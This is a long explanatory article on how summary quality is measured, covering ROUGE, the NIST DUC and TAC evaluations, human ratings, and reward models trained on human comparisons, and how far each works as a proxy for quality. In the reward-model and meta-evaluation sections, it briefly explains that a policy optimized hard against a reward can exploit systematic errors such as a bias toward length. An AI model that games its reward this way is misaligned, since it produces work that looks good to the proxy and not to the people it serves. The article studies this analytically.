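# What decades of summarization evaluation reveal about proxy rewards for quality

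## How summaries are scored and how reward models are trained

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to turn one or more texts into a shorter text that keeps their main content. *Automatic summarisation*, a survey by Orăsan (2019), credits the first attempt to a 1958 paper by Luhn, who noticed that word frequencies can indicate which sentences in a text are important. Summary evaluation is the problem of deciding how good a summary is. It is hard because a text has no single correct summary. Two careful people will pick somewhat different facts and put them in different words.

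Having people read and judge every summary is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for proxies, which are scores a computer can produce to stand in for quality. The best known is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and phrases a summary shares with one or more human-written summaries. A newer proxy is the reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of summaries and then gives any summary a number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a reward model to train a summarizer at OpenAI, partly because they regarded ROUGE as a "rough" proxy for quality. Researchers have had two decades to find out how ROUGE goes wrong. The question is whether a learned reward goes wrong in the same ways, and whether the fixes researchers developed for summaries still help.

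### Assessors and the NIST evaluations

Summaries come in two broad types. An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the source. An abstractive summary may use words that the source does not contain. For example, it can report that Germany "beat" Argentina when the article mentions only a win and a victorious team. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), which gives these definitions and this example, adds that extraction is easier because copying large chunks of text guarantees a certain level of grammar and accuracy, but only abstraction allows paraphrase and generalization.

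For most of the 2000s, researchers compared summarization systems mainly through evaluations run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST launched the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) in 2001 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The DUC Summarization Evaluations* (Harman and Over, 2002) reports that the research community had drawn up a roadmap for it. Each year, participants ran their systems on the same news articles and submitted the summaries for scoring. DUC ran until 2007, and in 2008 it became a track of a new series, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC).

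*DUC in context* (Over, Dang and Harman, 2007) reviews DUC's first six years, in which participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen. It distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which measures the quality of the summary itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how well the summary helps someone carry out a task. The DUC roadmap called for intrinsic evaluation first and extrinsic tests later. ROUGE and reward models are both intrinsic evaluations, because they score a text without measuring how well it helps a reader carry out a task.

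The most important measure in DUC's early years was coverage, which *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) describes. A person wrote a reference summary to compare the system's summary against. Someone divided it into clauses, and an assessor recorded how much of each clause's information the system's summary expressed. After 2001, the scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The summary's score was the average over all the clauses. In the 2002 task of summarizing single articles, the human summarizers averaged between 0.46 and 0.57, and the best system averaged 0.39. A baseline that took the first 100 words of the article averaged 0.37, and no system did significantly better. Journalists put the most important facts at the top, so the opening paragraph of a news article is already a fair summary.

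The assessors compared summaries written to a common limit. NIST's *DUC 2004* page sets the maximum at 665 bytes, roughly 100 words, for a short summary and 75 bytes for a very short one. NIST cut off any text over the limit and gave no bonus for shorter summaries, because the organizers assumed an application with a fixed amount of space, where extra text is useless and empty space is wasted. The limit also made the scores easier to interpret. Nenkova found that coverage in 2001 rose significantly as the target length went from 50 words to 400, so comparing summaries of unequal length would have confused good selection with length.

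The procedure grew more elaborate over time. For the last DUC, four assessors each wrote a reference of about 250 words for every topic, according to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. Assessors also graded each system's summary for linguistic quality and for responsiveness, or how well it answered the topic's question. NIST's *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines* call the lack of a single "gold standard" one of the main problems of the field. Assessors again wrote four references per set of articles, this time 100 words long. They scored content by the Pyramid method, which counts the statements a summary shares with the references, and graded readability and overall responsiveness separately.

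Judging on this scale takes a great deal of skilled labour, and NIST began early to limit how much it did. In 2004 it scored four of its five tasks by ROUGE alone and used human assessors only for the fifth, in which systems had to answer questions of the form "Who is X?". *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2009) reports automatic scores for all 71 submitted runs but human judgments for only 57.

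### ROUGE

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation and came from the Information Sciences Institute in California. Its basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 works with single words, ROUGE-2 with pairs of neighbouring words, and so on. To compare a candidate summary with a reference, one counts the n-grams that the two have in common. If an n-gram occurs a different number of times in the two texts, the smaller number counts. Then:

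ROUGE-N recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-N precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate, and precision is the share of the candidate that matches the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the candidate.

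Suppose the reference is "the storm closed the airport" and the candidate is "the storm did not close the airport". The reference has five words, the candidate has seven, and they share four ("the" twice, "storm" and "airport"). ROUGE-1 recall is therefore 4/5, precision is 4/7 and F1 is 0.67, even though the candidate means the opposite of the reference. The sentence "flights were grounded by bad weather" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

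| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the storm did not close the airport | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| the same, with stemming | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| the airport closed the storm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| flights were grounded by bad weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stemming means reducing words to a common stem before counting, so that "closed" and "close" match. NIST used it in its official DUC 2007 settings, but here it makes the problem worse by giving the false sentence perfect recall. Word order doesn't affect ROUGE-1, so the scrambled sentence in the third row gets full marks. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L exist to account for word order and give that sentence lower scores, but neither accounts for the effect of "not" on meaning.

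Five-word sentences exaggerate the problem, because two 100-word summaries of the same storm would share the name of the airport, the date and probably the number of stranded passengers, whatever their style. Extra references also help with paraphrase, but the gain is limited because, under the DUC 2007 settings, a summary's score was its average over the references. If one reference out of four read "bad weather grounded flights" and the other three shared no words with the paraphrase, the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 recall would rise only from 0 to 0.25.

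### Two collections of summaries

DUC's test sets held at most a few hundred articles, enough to test a system but not to train a neural network. Two much larger collections have since replaced them, and most experiments on proxies for summary quality use one or the other.

CNN/Daily Mail began as a reading test for machines. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail website. Each article came with a few bullet points that summarized parts of it in new words. The researchers removed a name from a bullet point and had a model fill it in using the article. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, then joined each article's bullet points in their original order and used the result as a reference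 summary. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 article-summary pairs for training, with articles averaging 781 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries averaging 56.

After the move from DUC, each article had one reference, which a news site had produced for its own readers, instead of four written by NIST's assessors for evaluation. The common length limit also disappeared, so a system could raise its recall simply by writing more. Nallapati and colleagues therefore reported F1 over the full length of each summary, which guards against this to some extent because extra words lower precision. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100. In 2017, the best model of See and colleagues reached 39.53 on ROUGE-1 and 17.28 on ROUGE-2, below the 40.34 and 17.70 obtained by copying the article's first three sentences. The opening of a news story had been just as hard to beat in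 2002.

The other collection comes from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a line or two summing it up. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) searched 286 million submissions and 1.6 billion comments for the marker, removed posts by automated accounts, and split each remaining post at the marker into a text and its summary, which gave them about 4 million pairs. The median summary length is 22 words for submissions and 15 for comments, and each summary was written by the same person as the post. Some TL;DRs ask for help or pass judgment instead of summarizing. For example, one user describes a travel kit for making coffee, then uses the TL;DR to ask which grinder would fit in it.

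Stiennon and colleagues cut this collection to 123,169 posts. They kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, so that length would have less influence on judgments of quality. They preferred Reddit posts to CNN/Daily Mail news articles mainly because simple copying already does so well on the articles.

### From comparisons to a reward

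Stiennon and colleagues start with a language model already trained to imitate the Reddit summaries. In the first step, hired labelers see a post with two summaries and choose the one that more faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons.

Next comes the reward model. The researchers take a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average, over all the comparisons:

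loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It converts the difference between the model's two scores into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer one summary to the other. When the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88 per cent and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and training raises the scores of preferred summaries and lowers those of rejected ones.

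The loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding 10 points to every score would not change it. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries score 0 on average. The training data record each labeler's choice as a single bit, which doesn't show whether the labeler preferred a summary because it was more accurate, covered more or read better.

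In the last step the reward model takes the labelers' place. A second copy of the language model, called the policy, writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The policy does not train on the raw score, though. The quantity it learns to raise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

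where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original, imitation-trained model gave it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, for instance, a summary that has become ten times as probable as it was under the original model loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

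Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL term. It encourages the policy to keep exploring rather than settle on one narrow way of writing, and it keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more for a proxy, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons between summaries of a fairly narrow type. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations that no labeler has checked. The KL term discourages the policy from producing text whose scores are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make those scores more accurate.

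ROUGE is a fixed formula that needs a human-written reference for every text it scores, while a reward model needs people's choices only for training and then scores a summary using just the summary and its source. There is good reason to expect a reward model to avoid some of ROUGE's cruder errors. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in reference summaries, which left most of the words in place, their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2 per cent of the time. But they also found that optimizing hard enough against either a reward model or ROUGE eventually made the summaries worse. A reward model may also learn to favour features that sway people for the wrong reasons, such as length or a confident tone, and so could have faults that ROUGE does not.

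## Reference summaries and human ratings as standards of quality

To tell whether a proxy has gone wrong, we need to know what it is supposed to measure. "Quality" in a summary can mean at least four things. Content selection means including the important information and leaving out the rest. Linguistic quality is how well the text reads. Faithfulness means that the source supports everything in the summary. Usefulness is how much the summary helps a reader with some task. A summary can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. For example, it may read well but give the wrong death toll, or be accurate but not help a reader who only wanted to know whether the airport had reopened.

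Researchers have mostly measured the quality of summaries against human-written summaries or human ratings. A summary that does well by one standard can do badly by the other.

### Measuring the components separately

Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* describes how NIST's assessors graded the language of each summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on five questions, all of which they could answer without looking at the source. The questions covered grammaticality, needless repetition, referential clarity (whether a reader can tell what "he" or "the company" refers to), focus, and structure and coherence.

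Assessors graded each summary's responsiveness from 1 to 5, based on how much of its information helped answer the topic's question, such as what American tobacco companies did overseas in the early 1990s. In earlier years this grade had mixed content with readability. In 2005 NIST told assessors to ignore the writing unless it got in the way of the information, and in 2006 assessors gave two grades, one for content alone and one for the summary as a whole.

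The 2005 results show why it matters to score language and responsiveness separately. NIST's baseline, which returned the first 250 words of the most recent article, ranked first among the 32 automatic systems on four of the five language questions but 29th for responsiveness. A system from the Information Sciences Institute ranked first for responsiveness and last for grammaticality. Readers could see these differences because NIST published no combined score. A reward model outputs only a combined score, and the labelers' choices determine how much weight fluency gets relative to content.

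| Component | How NIST measured it in DUC | What a rater has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Content selection | Coverage, Pyramid, responsiveness | The summary, and either the source or a reference |
| Linguistic quality | Five questions | The summary alone |
| Faithfulness | No separate grade in 2005 | The summary and the source |
| Usefulness | Responsiveness, as a simulation | The summary, with a task to carry out |

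Faithfulness was a smaller worry in 2005 because most systems copied sentences from the source. Once systems began to write their own sentences, researchers started grading faithfulness separately, often calling it "consistency".

Usefulness is the hardest of the four to measure, because somebody has to use the summary. NIST's slides for DUC 2006 list responsiveness as a "simulated" extrinsic measure. Assessors judged how well a summary would meet a need for information, but did not use it themselves. An earlier US government evaluation, SUMMAC, did give people a task. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports tests of 16 systems with 51 professional information analysts, who each worked for about 16 to 20 hours.

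In the main test, an analyst was shown either a full article or a summary, without being told which, and decided whether it was relevant to a given topic. The researchers compared these decisions with earlier relevance judgments of the full articles. With full text, analysts took 59 seconds per decision and reached an F-score (F1) of 0.67. With summaries of whatever length the systems chose, they took 33 seconds and reached 0.64, a difference in F-score that was not statistically significant. Summaries limited to a tenth of the article's length cut the time to 20 seconds but lowered the F-score to 0.53, mainly because analysts missed relevant documents.

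In a harder test, analysts sorted documents into categories. Short summaries cut the time from 43 seconds to 25, with an F-score of 0.43 against 0.50 for full text. Longer summaries saved no time. The best summary length therefore depended on the task.

Task-based tests of relevance miss many factual errors, because an analyst can recognize an article about prison overcrowding from a summary that gets the number of prisoners wrong. A test that takes 800 to 1,000 hours of skilled work is also impractical to repeat every time someone changes a system.

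### How much human summaries differ

A reference summary takes less human work than ratings, since a person writes it once and any number of systems can then be compared with it. The comparison depends on good summaries resembling the reference, so it is less reliable the more good summaries differ from one another.

In 2005, NIST tried to limit the variation by giving its summarizers a specific question and telling them whether the answer should be general or detailed. Nine people wrote summaries for each of 20 topics, and four people for each of the other 30. The instruction about detail had little effect. Dang reports that the 250-word limit mattered much more to what people included, and that two of the ten assessors ignored the instruction. When NIST scored each person's summaries against the other people's, average ROUGE-2 recall was between 0.09 and 0.12, so only about a tenth of the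 word pairs in one person's summary appeared in another's.

A system's score depends partly on whose summary serves as the reference. *References Matter* (2025) measures this effect on three collections with several human summaries per text. The largest set of references comes from SummEval, a 2021 collection of summaries and ratings for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Each article has the news site's original bullet points and ten summaries by crowd workers. The researchers picked references at random, ranked 20 systems by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

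With one reference per article, the average tau between two ROUGE-1 rankings was 0.51, which means that two equally legitimate choices of reference put about three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the same order. ROUGE-L was slightly steadier at 0.62. Metrics that allow for differences in wording were steadier still. METEOR, which also matches synonyms, reached 0.76, and BLEURT, a neural network trained on human judgments, reached 0.86.

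Rankings become steadier with more references. The version of ROUGE that keeps the best match among several references needed five to ten to produce rankings as steady as those from BERTScore with only one, where BERTScore is a metric that compares the meanings of words numerically. DUC provides only four references, and CNN/Daily Mail provides one.

The problem varies in severity. On very short summaries from DUC 2004, limited to 75 characters, the average tau for ROUGE-1 was 0.99, perhaps because the limit leaves little room for variation. Dang also cites an earlier analysis of DUC in which rankings based on a single reference stayed stable when NIST averaged over many sets of documents and many assessors. Reference variation is thus partly noise that a larger test can reduce. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, since a metric that only counted words would give the same ranking whatever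 the reference. BLEURT was stable but often agreed less well with human ratings of individual summaries than ROUGE did with only one reference.

### Summaries that people preferred and ROUGE scored low

Averaging over more articles cannot help if the reference summaries are poor. Large language models exposed this problem because they could summarize an article on request without training on reference summaries.

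In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with BRIO, which then held the best published ROUGE scores, and T0, a general-purpose model. BRIO and T0 had both been trained on summary collections. The researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022 to avoid texts that GPT-3 might have seen in training. For each article, three people picked the best and worst summaries and explained their choices. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of quality and asked them to go by what they would like to see while browsing the web.

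By majority vote, GPT-3 had the best summary for 58 per cent of the CNN articles, against 36 per cent for BRIO and 8 per cent for T0 (ties were possible). For the BBC articles, the shares were 57 per cent for GPT-3, 30 per cent for T0 and 20 per cent for BRIO.

The researchers then computed automatic scores on 500 articles from each of four standard test sets, and GPT-3 scored badly. Its ROUGE-L score on CNN articles was 24.7, compared with 31.4 for BRIO. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles, GPT-3 scored 20.6 and BRIO 41.0. Researchers had generally trusted differences of five points or more to match human preferences. The votes and the scores come from different articles, but that probably doesn't explain the mismatch between them, because the gap is too large and too consistent.

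T0 had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on the three collections it had been trained on, and slightly lower scores on Newsroom, the only one it had not been trained on. Much of the advantage in ROUGE therefore seems to have come from learning how a particular set of references is written. Reference-free metrics did not solve the problem either, since none of those in the study ranked the three systems as people did on both kinds of article.

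Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired crowd workers to rate reference summaries in the same way as summaries from ten language models and two models trained on summary collections. Three workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance and marked it as faithful or unfaithful.

| Summaries | Faithful, CNN/Daily Mail | Relevance, CNN/Daily Mail | Faithful, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
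|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| BRIO | 94% | 4.40 | 58% | 3.89 |
| Existing references | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |

The references did worse than most of the systems. The XSum figure arose because the dataset uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article, so the summary often contains facts that the remaining text does not. A model trained on such references learns to add unsupported facts. Even showing the instruction-trained GPT-3 five XSum references as examples lowered its faithfulness from 97 to 77 per cent.

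Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Workers judged 93 per cent of a sample of these summaries faithful. When the researchers scored systems on XSum articles against the original references, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. The relationship became clearly positive when they used the freelancers' summaries as references instead. Some of the problems attributed to ROUGE were therefore due to the references.

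Even with better references, closer resemblance to them no longer shows that a system has improved if it already writes as well as the people who supply them. When raters compared the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's, matched for length, they preferred each about equally often. One rater, who was also one of the writers, wrote in an abstractive style but preferred GPT-3's summaries, which copied much more from the article, 57 per cent of the time. This person's references and ratings would therefore have favoured different kinds of summary.

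### Ratings with and without the source

The case against ROUGE in these studies rests on human ratings, so it matters what the ratings measure. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared several ways of asking people about the same summaries, as part of building a benchmark called RoSE. They took 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and the summaries of 12 systems, all of them trained on reference summaries. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test scored each summary from 1 to 5 under three different sets of instructions:

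- Without the article: workers imagined that the text summarized a longer news story and rated how good it seemed.
- With the article: workers rated how well the summary captured the article's key points.
- With the reference: workers rated how similar the summary's content was to the reference summary's.

A fourth procedure, which counted separate statements from the reference, gave results close to those of the third.

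Across the 12 systems, workers' average ratings with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926, so the ratings without the article closely predicted how the systems ranked with it. Ratings with the article and ratings of similarity to the reference should both reflect content selection, but their correlation was −0.247. Ratings with and without the article both rose strongly with summary length.

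Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. A worker's rating with the article correlated on average at 0.404 with their own rating without it, but at only 0.188 with the average rating other workers gave with the article. A worker's opinion before reading the article was thus a better guide to their rating after reading it than the opinions of other people who had read it.

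The experiment shows that high ratings from people who had access to the source are weak evidence that they used it, but it doesn't prove that the workers ignored the articles. There were only four workers, and a clear, informative summary tends to look good whether or not one has read the source. The choice of material also made the source less important. BRIO was among the 12 systems, and Zhang and colleagues' raters found 94 per cent of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries faithful, so reading the article would seldom have exposed an error. On XSum, where the figure for BRIO was 58 per cent, reading the article could have changed many more ratings.

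The same team added GPT-3, T0 and the reference summaries to the comparison:

| Summaries | Average words | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| References | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

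The systems rank in the same order whether or not raters see the article. Length alone doesn't explain GPT-3's lead, because BART's summaries were equally long. People liked the way GPT-3 wrote even when they knew nothing about the article, so some of the preference that Goyal and colleagues found may have had little to do with how well GPT-3 summarized. They acknowledge that GPT-3's training may have included human preferences between summaries. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may overfit to open-ended ratings like these, by learning what raters like in general rather than how to do the task. Ratings could then favour systems that learned raters' tastes, much as ROUGE had favoured systems that learned the style of the references.

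### Agreement between raters

If a rating measures a property of the summary, different raters should give similar ratings. Researchers often check this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa, which Mani and colleagues used, has a similar scale.

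| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mani and colleagues | Whether a full article is relevant to a topic | 0.38 |
| Mani and colleagues | Which category a full article belongs to | 0.29 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of two summaries is better overall | 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of two summaries contains more facts | 0.32 |
| Liu and colleagues | Quality, without the article | 0.35 |
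| Liu and colleagues | Quality, with the article | 0.22 |
| Liu and colleagues | Similarity to the reference | 0.27 |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a summary contains a given statement | 0.75 |

Raters agree more when the question is narrower. Zhang and colleagues' raters agreed at close to chance level on which summary was better, but the same people, looking at the same pairs, agreed moderately on which contained more facts. The low agreement on quality need not mean that they were careless, because small differences in taste decide the choice when two summaries are about equally good. Goyal and colleagues also found little agreement on preference. All three raters chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30 per cent of the articles, even though it clearly won by majority vote.

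Liu and colleagues' workers agreed with each other less when they had the article than when they didn't. This may be because people who read an article disagree about which of its facts matter, while most people notice the same awkward sentence in a summary.

Ratings also depend on the rater's expertise. Liu and colleagues, citing SummEval, report that ratings by crowd workers and experts can be almost uncorrelated. Replacing experts with cheaper raters may therefore change what an evaluation measures, and hiring more crowd workers would not correct this.

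Averaging ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement. In DUC 2005, a second group of assessors regraded responsiveness on 20 topics. Individual grades varied, but the two groups' average grades for the automatic systems had a correlation of 0.82. However, averaging doesn't remove biases that raters share. If nearly everyone slightly favors long, smooth summaries, adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove that preference.

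### Preference as the standard, or as another proxy

One view is that human preference defines quality. A summary exists to serve its readers, so if they prefer one summary to another, no formula can prove them wrong. Goyal and colleagues took a similar approach in their study and concluded that there is no universal definition of a good summary. On this view, ROUGE failed when it scored GPT-3 low, disagreement between raters reflects real differences in what people want, and a reward model trained on preferences has the right target even if it learns it imperfectly.

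The alternative is to treat a rating as a proxy for considered judgment, meaning what the rater would conclude after reading the source carefully for a definite purpose. NIST's assessors came fairly close to this. They had usually written the topic's question and chosen its documents, and they had spent about five hours writing their own summary. A crowd worker who spends a minute or two on a summary is estimating what such a person would say. The estimate can be wrong, so it makes sense to look for systematic errors in ratings, as researchers have in ROUGE.

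This view fits the RoSE results better, but someone has to decide how much care is enough and what the summary is for. Liu and colleagues recommend stating in advance exactly which quality an evaluation should measure. They favour checking summaries against references because this leaves less room for raters' general taste. That makes ratings more consistent, but it brings back the weaknesses of the references, which were the summaries their own workers liked least. Zhang and colleagues would instead test summaries in real applications, where the reader's purpose determines which qualities matter most. Goyal and colleagues also call practical use the ultimate test, an approach SUMMAC had taken in 1998.

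The difference between the two views is clearest when a rater has not read the source. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed an airport for six hours and stranded 400 passengers. One summary repeats these facts. Another gives the number of passengers as 4,000 and adds that the closure was the worst disruption in a decade, which the article does not mention. A rater who sees only the summaries might well choose the second because it is more vivid and seems more informative.

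Few people would accept that the second summary is better, though it must be if preference defines quality. A defender of preferences could reasonably reply that the rater wanted to know what had happened and would switch after seeing the article. But the defender is then judging quality by the choice the rater would have made after checking, which means the actual choice was a proxy.

The objection applies more to some components of quality than to others. A rater can judge grammar and coherence without consulting the source, an assumption behind DUC's five language questions. But judging content selection requires knowing what the summary left out, and judging faithfulness requires comparing its statements with the source. SUMMAC's analysts also often saw only a summary, but this did no harm because the researchers checked the analysts' decisions against judgments of the full articles,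 a check that preference ratings usually lack.

Some raters do read the source. Goyal and colleagues told their raters to check the facts, and many who chose BRIO's BBC summaries as the worst said that the information was misleading or wrong. But the choice that a reward model learns from doesn't show whether the labeler read the source. If enough labelers choose the summary with 4,000 passengers, training will raise the scores of summaries like it. Training is also unlikely to teach the model to compare a summary with its source if the labelers' choices didn't depend on that comparison.

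## What a correlation with human judgment shows

Researchers usually justify a proxy by showing that it agrees with people's ratings of the same summaries, a test called meta-evaluation. Even if the ratings are sound, a high correlation can mean less than it seems, because it depends on which summaries the researchers compare and how much they differ in quality.

### Two levels of agreement

Suppose that J systems each summarize the same N articles. Let x_ij be the metric's score for system j's summary of article i, and z_ij the human score for the same summary. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the two standard ways to compare them:

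system-level correlation = corr[(x̄_1, …, x̄_J), (z̄_1, …, z̄_J)]

summary-level correlation = (1/N) × Σ_i corr[(x_i1, …, x_iJ), (z_i1, …, z_iJ)]

Here x̄_j and z̄_j are system j's average scores over all the articles. The system-level figure measures whether the metric ranks whole systems as people do. The summary-level figure, which is averaged over the articles, measures whether the metric ranks different summaries of the same article as people do.

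"Corr" can be any of three common measures, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rho does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of items both sets put in the same order. If there are no ties, that share of pairs is (1 + tau) ÷ 2.

In the following example, people prefer system A to B and B to C on all three articles. The numbers are the metric's scores.

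| | System A | System B | System C | Spearman correlation with the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Article 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Article 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Average score | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 1.0 |

The average scores put the systems in the right order, so the system-level correlation is 1. The summary-level correlation is (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or about −0.17. System A comes first overall only because of its 9 on the first article.

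This metric would help someone choose a system but not a summary. Keeping the highest-scoring summary of each article means taking A's for the first, B's for the second and C's for the third. One of these is the best summary of its article, one is middling and one is the worst, which is no better than choosing at random.

Training a policy requires a reward that agrees with human judgment within each article, because training compares a summary's score with the scores of other possible summaries of the same text. It doesn't use system averages. Training covers many texts, so random errors in the reward partly cancel out and mainly slow learning. Systematic errors, such as extra points for length, don't cancel out, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

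A metric can also agree with human judgment better at the summary level than at the system level. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) tested MoverScore, which measures the distance in meaning between the words of a summary and those of the reference. On summaries from 11 extractive systems, its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.74 at the summary level but only 0.05 at the system level. One likely reason is that good systems have very similar averages, so a small but consistent bias can put them in the wrong order even if the metric ranks the summaries of each article fairly well.

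### From the TAC systems to modern ones

ROUGE's reputation rests on system-level results. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, used four years of NIST's TAC evaluations, with 43 to 58 automatic systems a year. For each pair of systems, they checked whether ROUGE and NIST's assessors gave the same one the higher score. ROUGE-2 agreed with the assessors' Pyramid scores on 89 per cent of pairs and with their responsiveness grades on 83 per cent. ROUGE-2 and the assessors showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions on fewer than 0.5 per cent of pairs.

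The best version of ROUGE depended on which summarizers were being compared. ROUGE-2 was best at telling automatic systems apart, but ROUGE-1 was better at telling human summarizers from automatic ones, with 99 per cent agreement against 94 per cent for ROUGE-2.

Agreement also depended heavily on how far apart two systems' scores were. ROUGE ranked the wrong system higher about half the time when their ROUGE-2 scores differed by less than 0.013 (1.3 points on the usual 100-point scale), but was always right when they differed by more than 0.04. Owczarzak and colleagues warned that their high overall figures came from comparing very different systems, "some very good, others bad".

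By 2019 standards, most of the TAC summaries were mediocre. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, asked whether metrics could still be trusted on better summaries. No human ratings of such summaries existed, so Peyrard compared metrics with one another. A search algorithm generated summaries that scored highly on each of five metrics, and Peyrard kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric.

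The correlation (tau) between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the summaries that NIST's assessors had judged, but −0.19 on the new high-scoring summaries. For ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both compare pairs of words, it fell from 0.89 to 0.28. If metrics disagree this much, at least some of them must disagree with people, but the experiment couldn't show which.

Bhandari and colleagues collected human judgments of recent summarization systems in a dataset called REALSumm. It covers 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each summarized by 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. The researchers divided each reference summary into short statements, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which statements each system's summary contained.

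MoverScore and JS-2 had been the best metrics for comparing TAC systems, but their correlation with human scores was only about 0.1 for the extractive systems in REALSumm. ROUGE-2 did best overall on REALSumm. Among only the top few systems, every metric agreed less with human scores when the group mixed extractive and abstractive systems, and some correlations became negative, but ROUGE-2 kept a high correlation among abstractive systems alone. Bhandari and colleagues ran no significance tests on these smaller groups because the groups had so few systems.

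ROUGE had an advantage in REALSumm because the human scores also measured how much of the reference a summary contained. If a reference left out an important fact, including that fact in a summary would raise neither the ROUGE score nor the human score.

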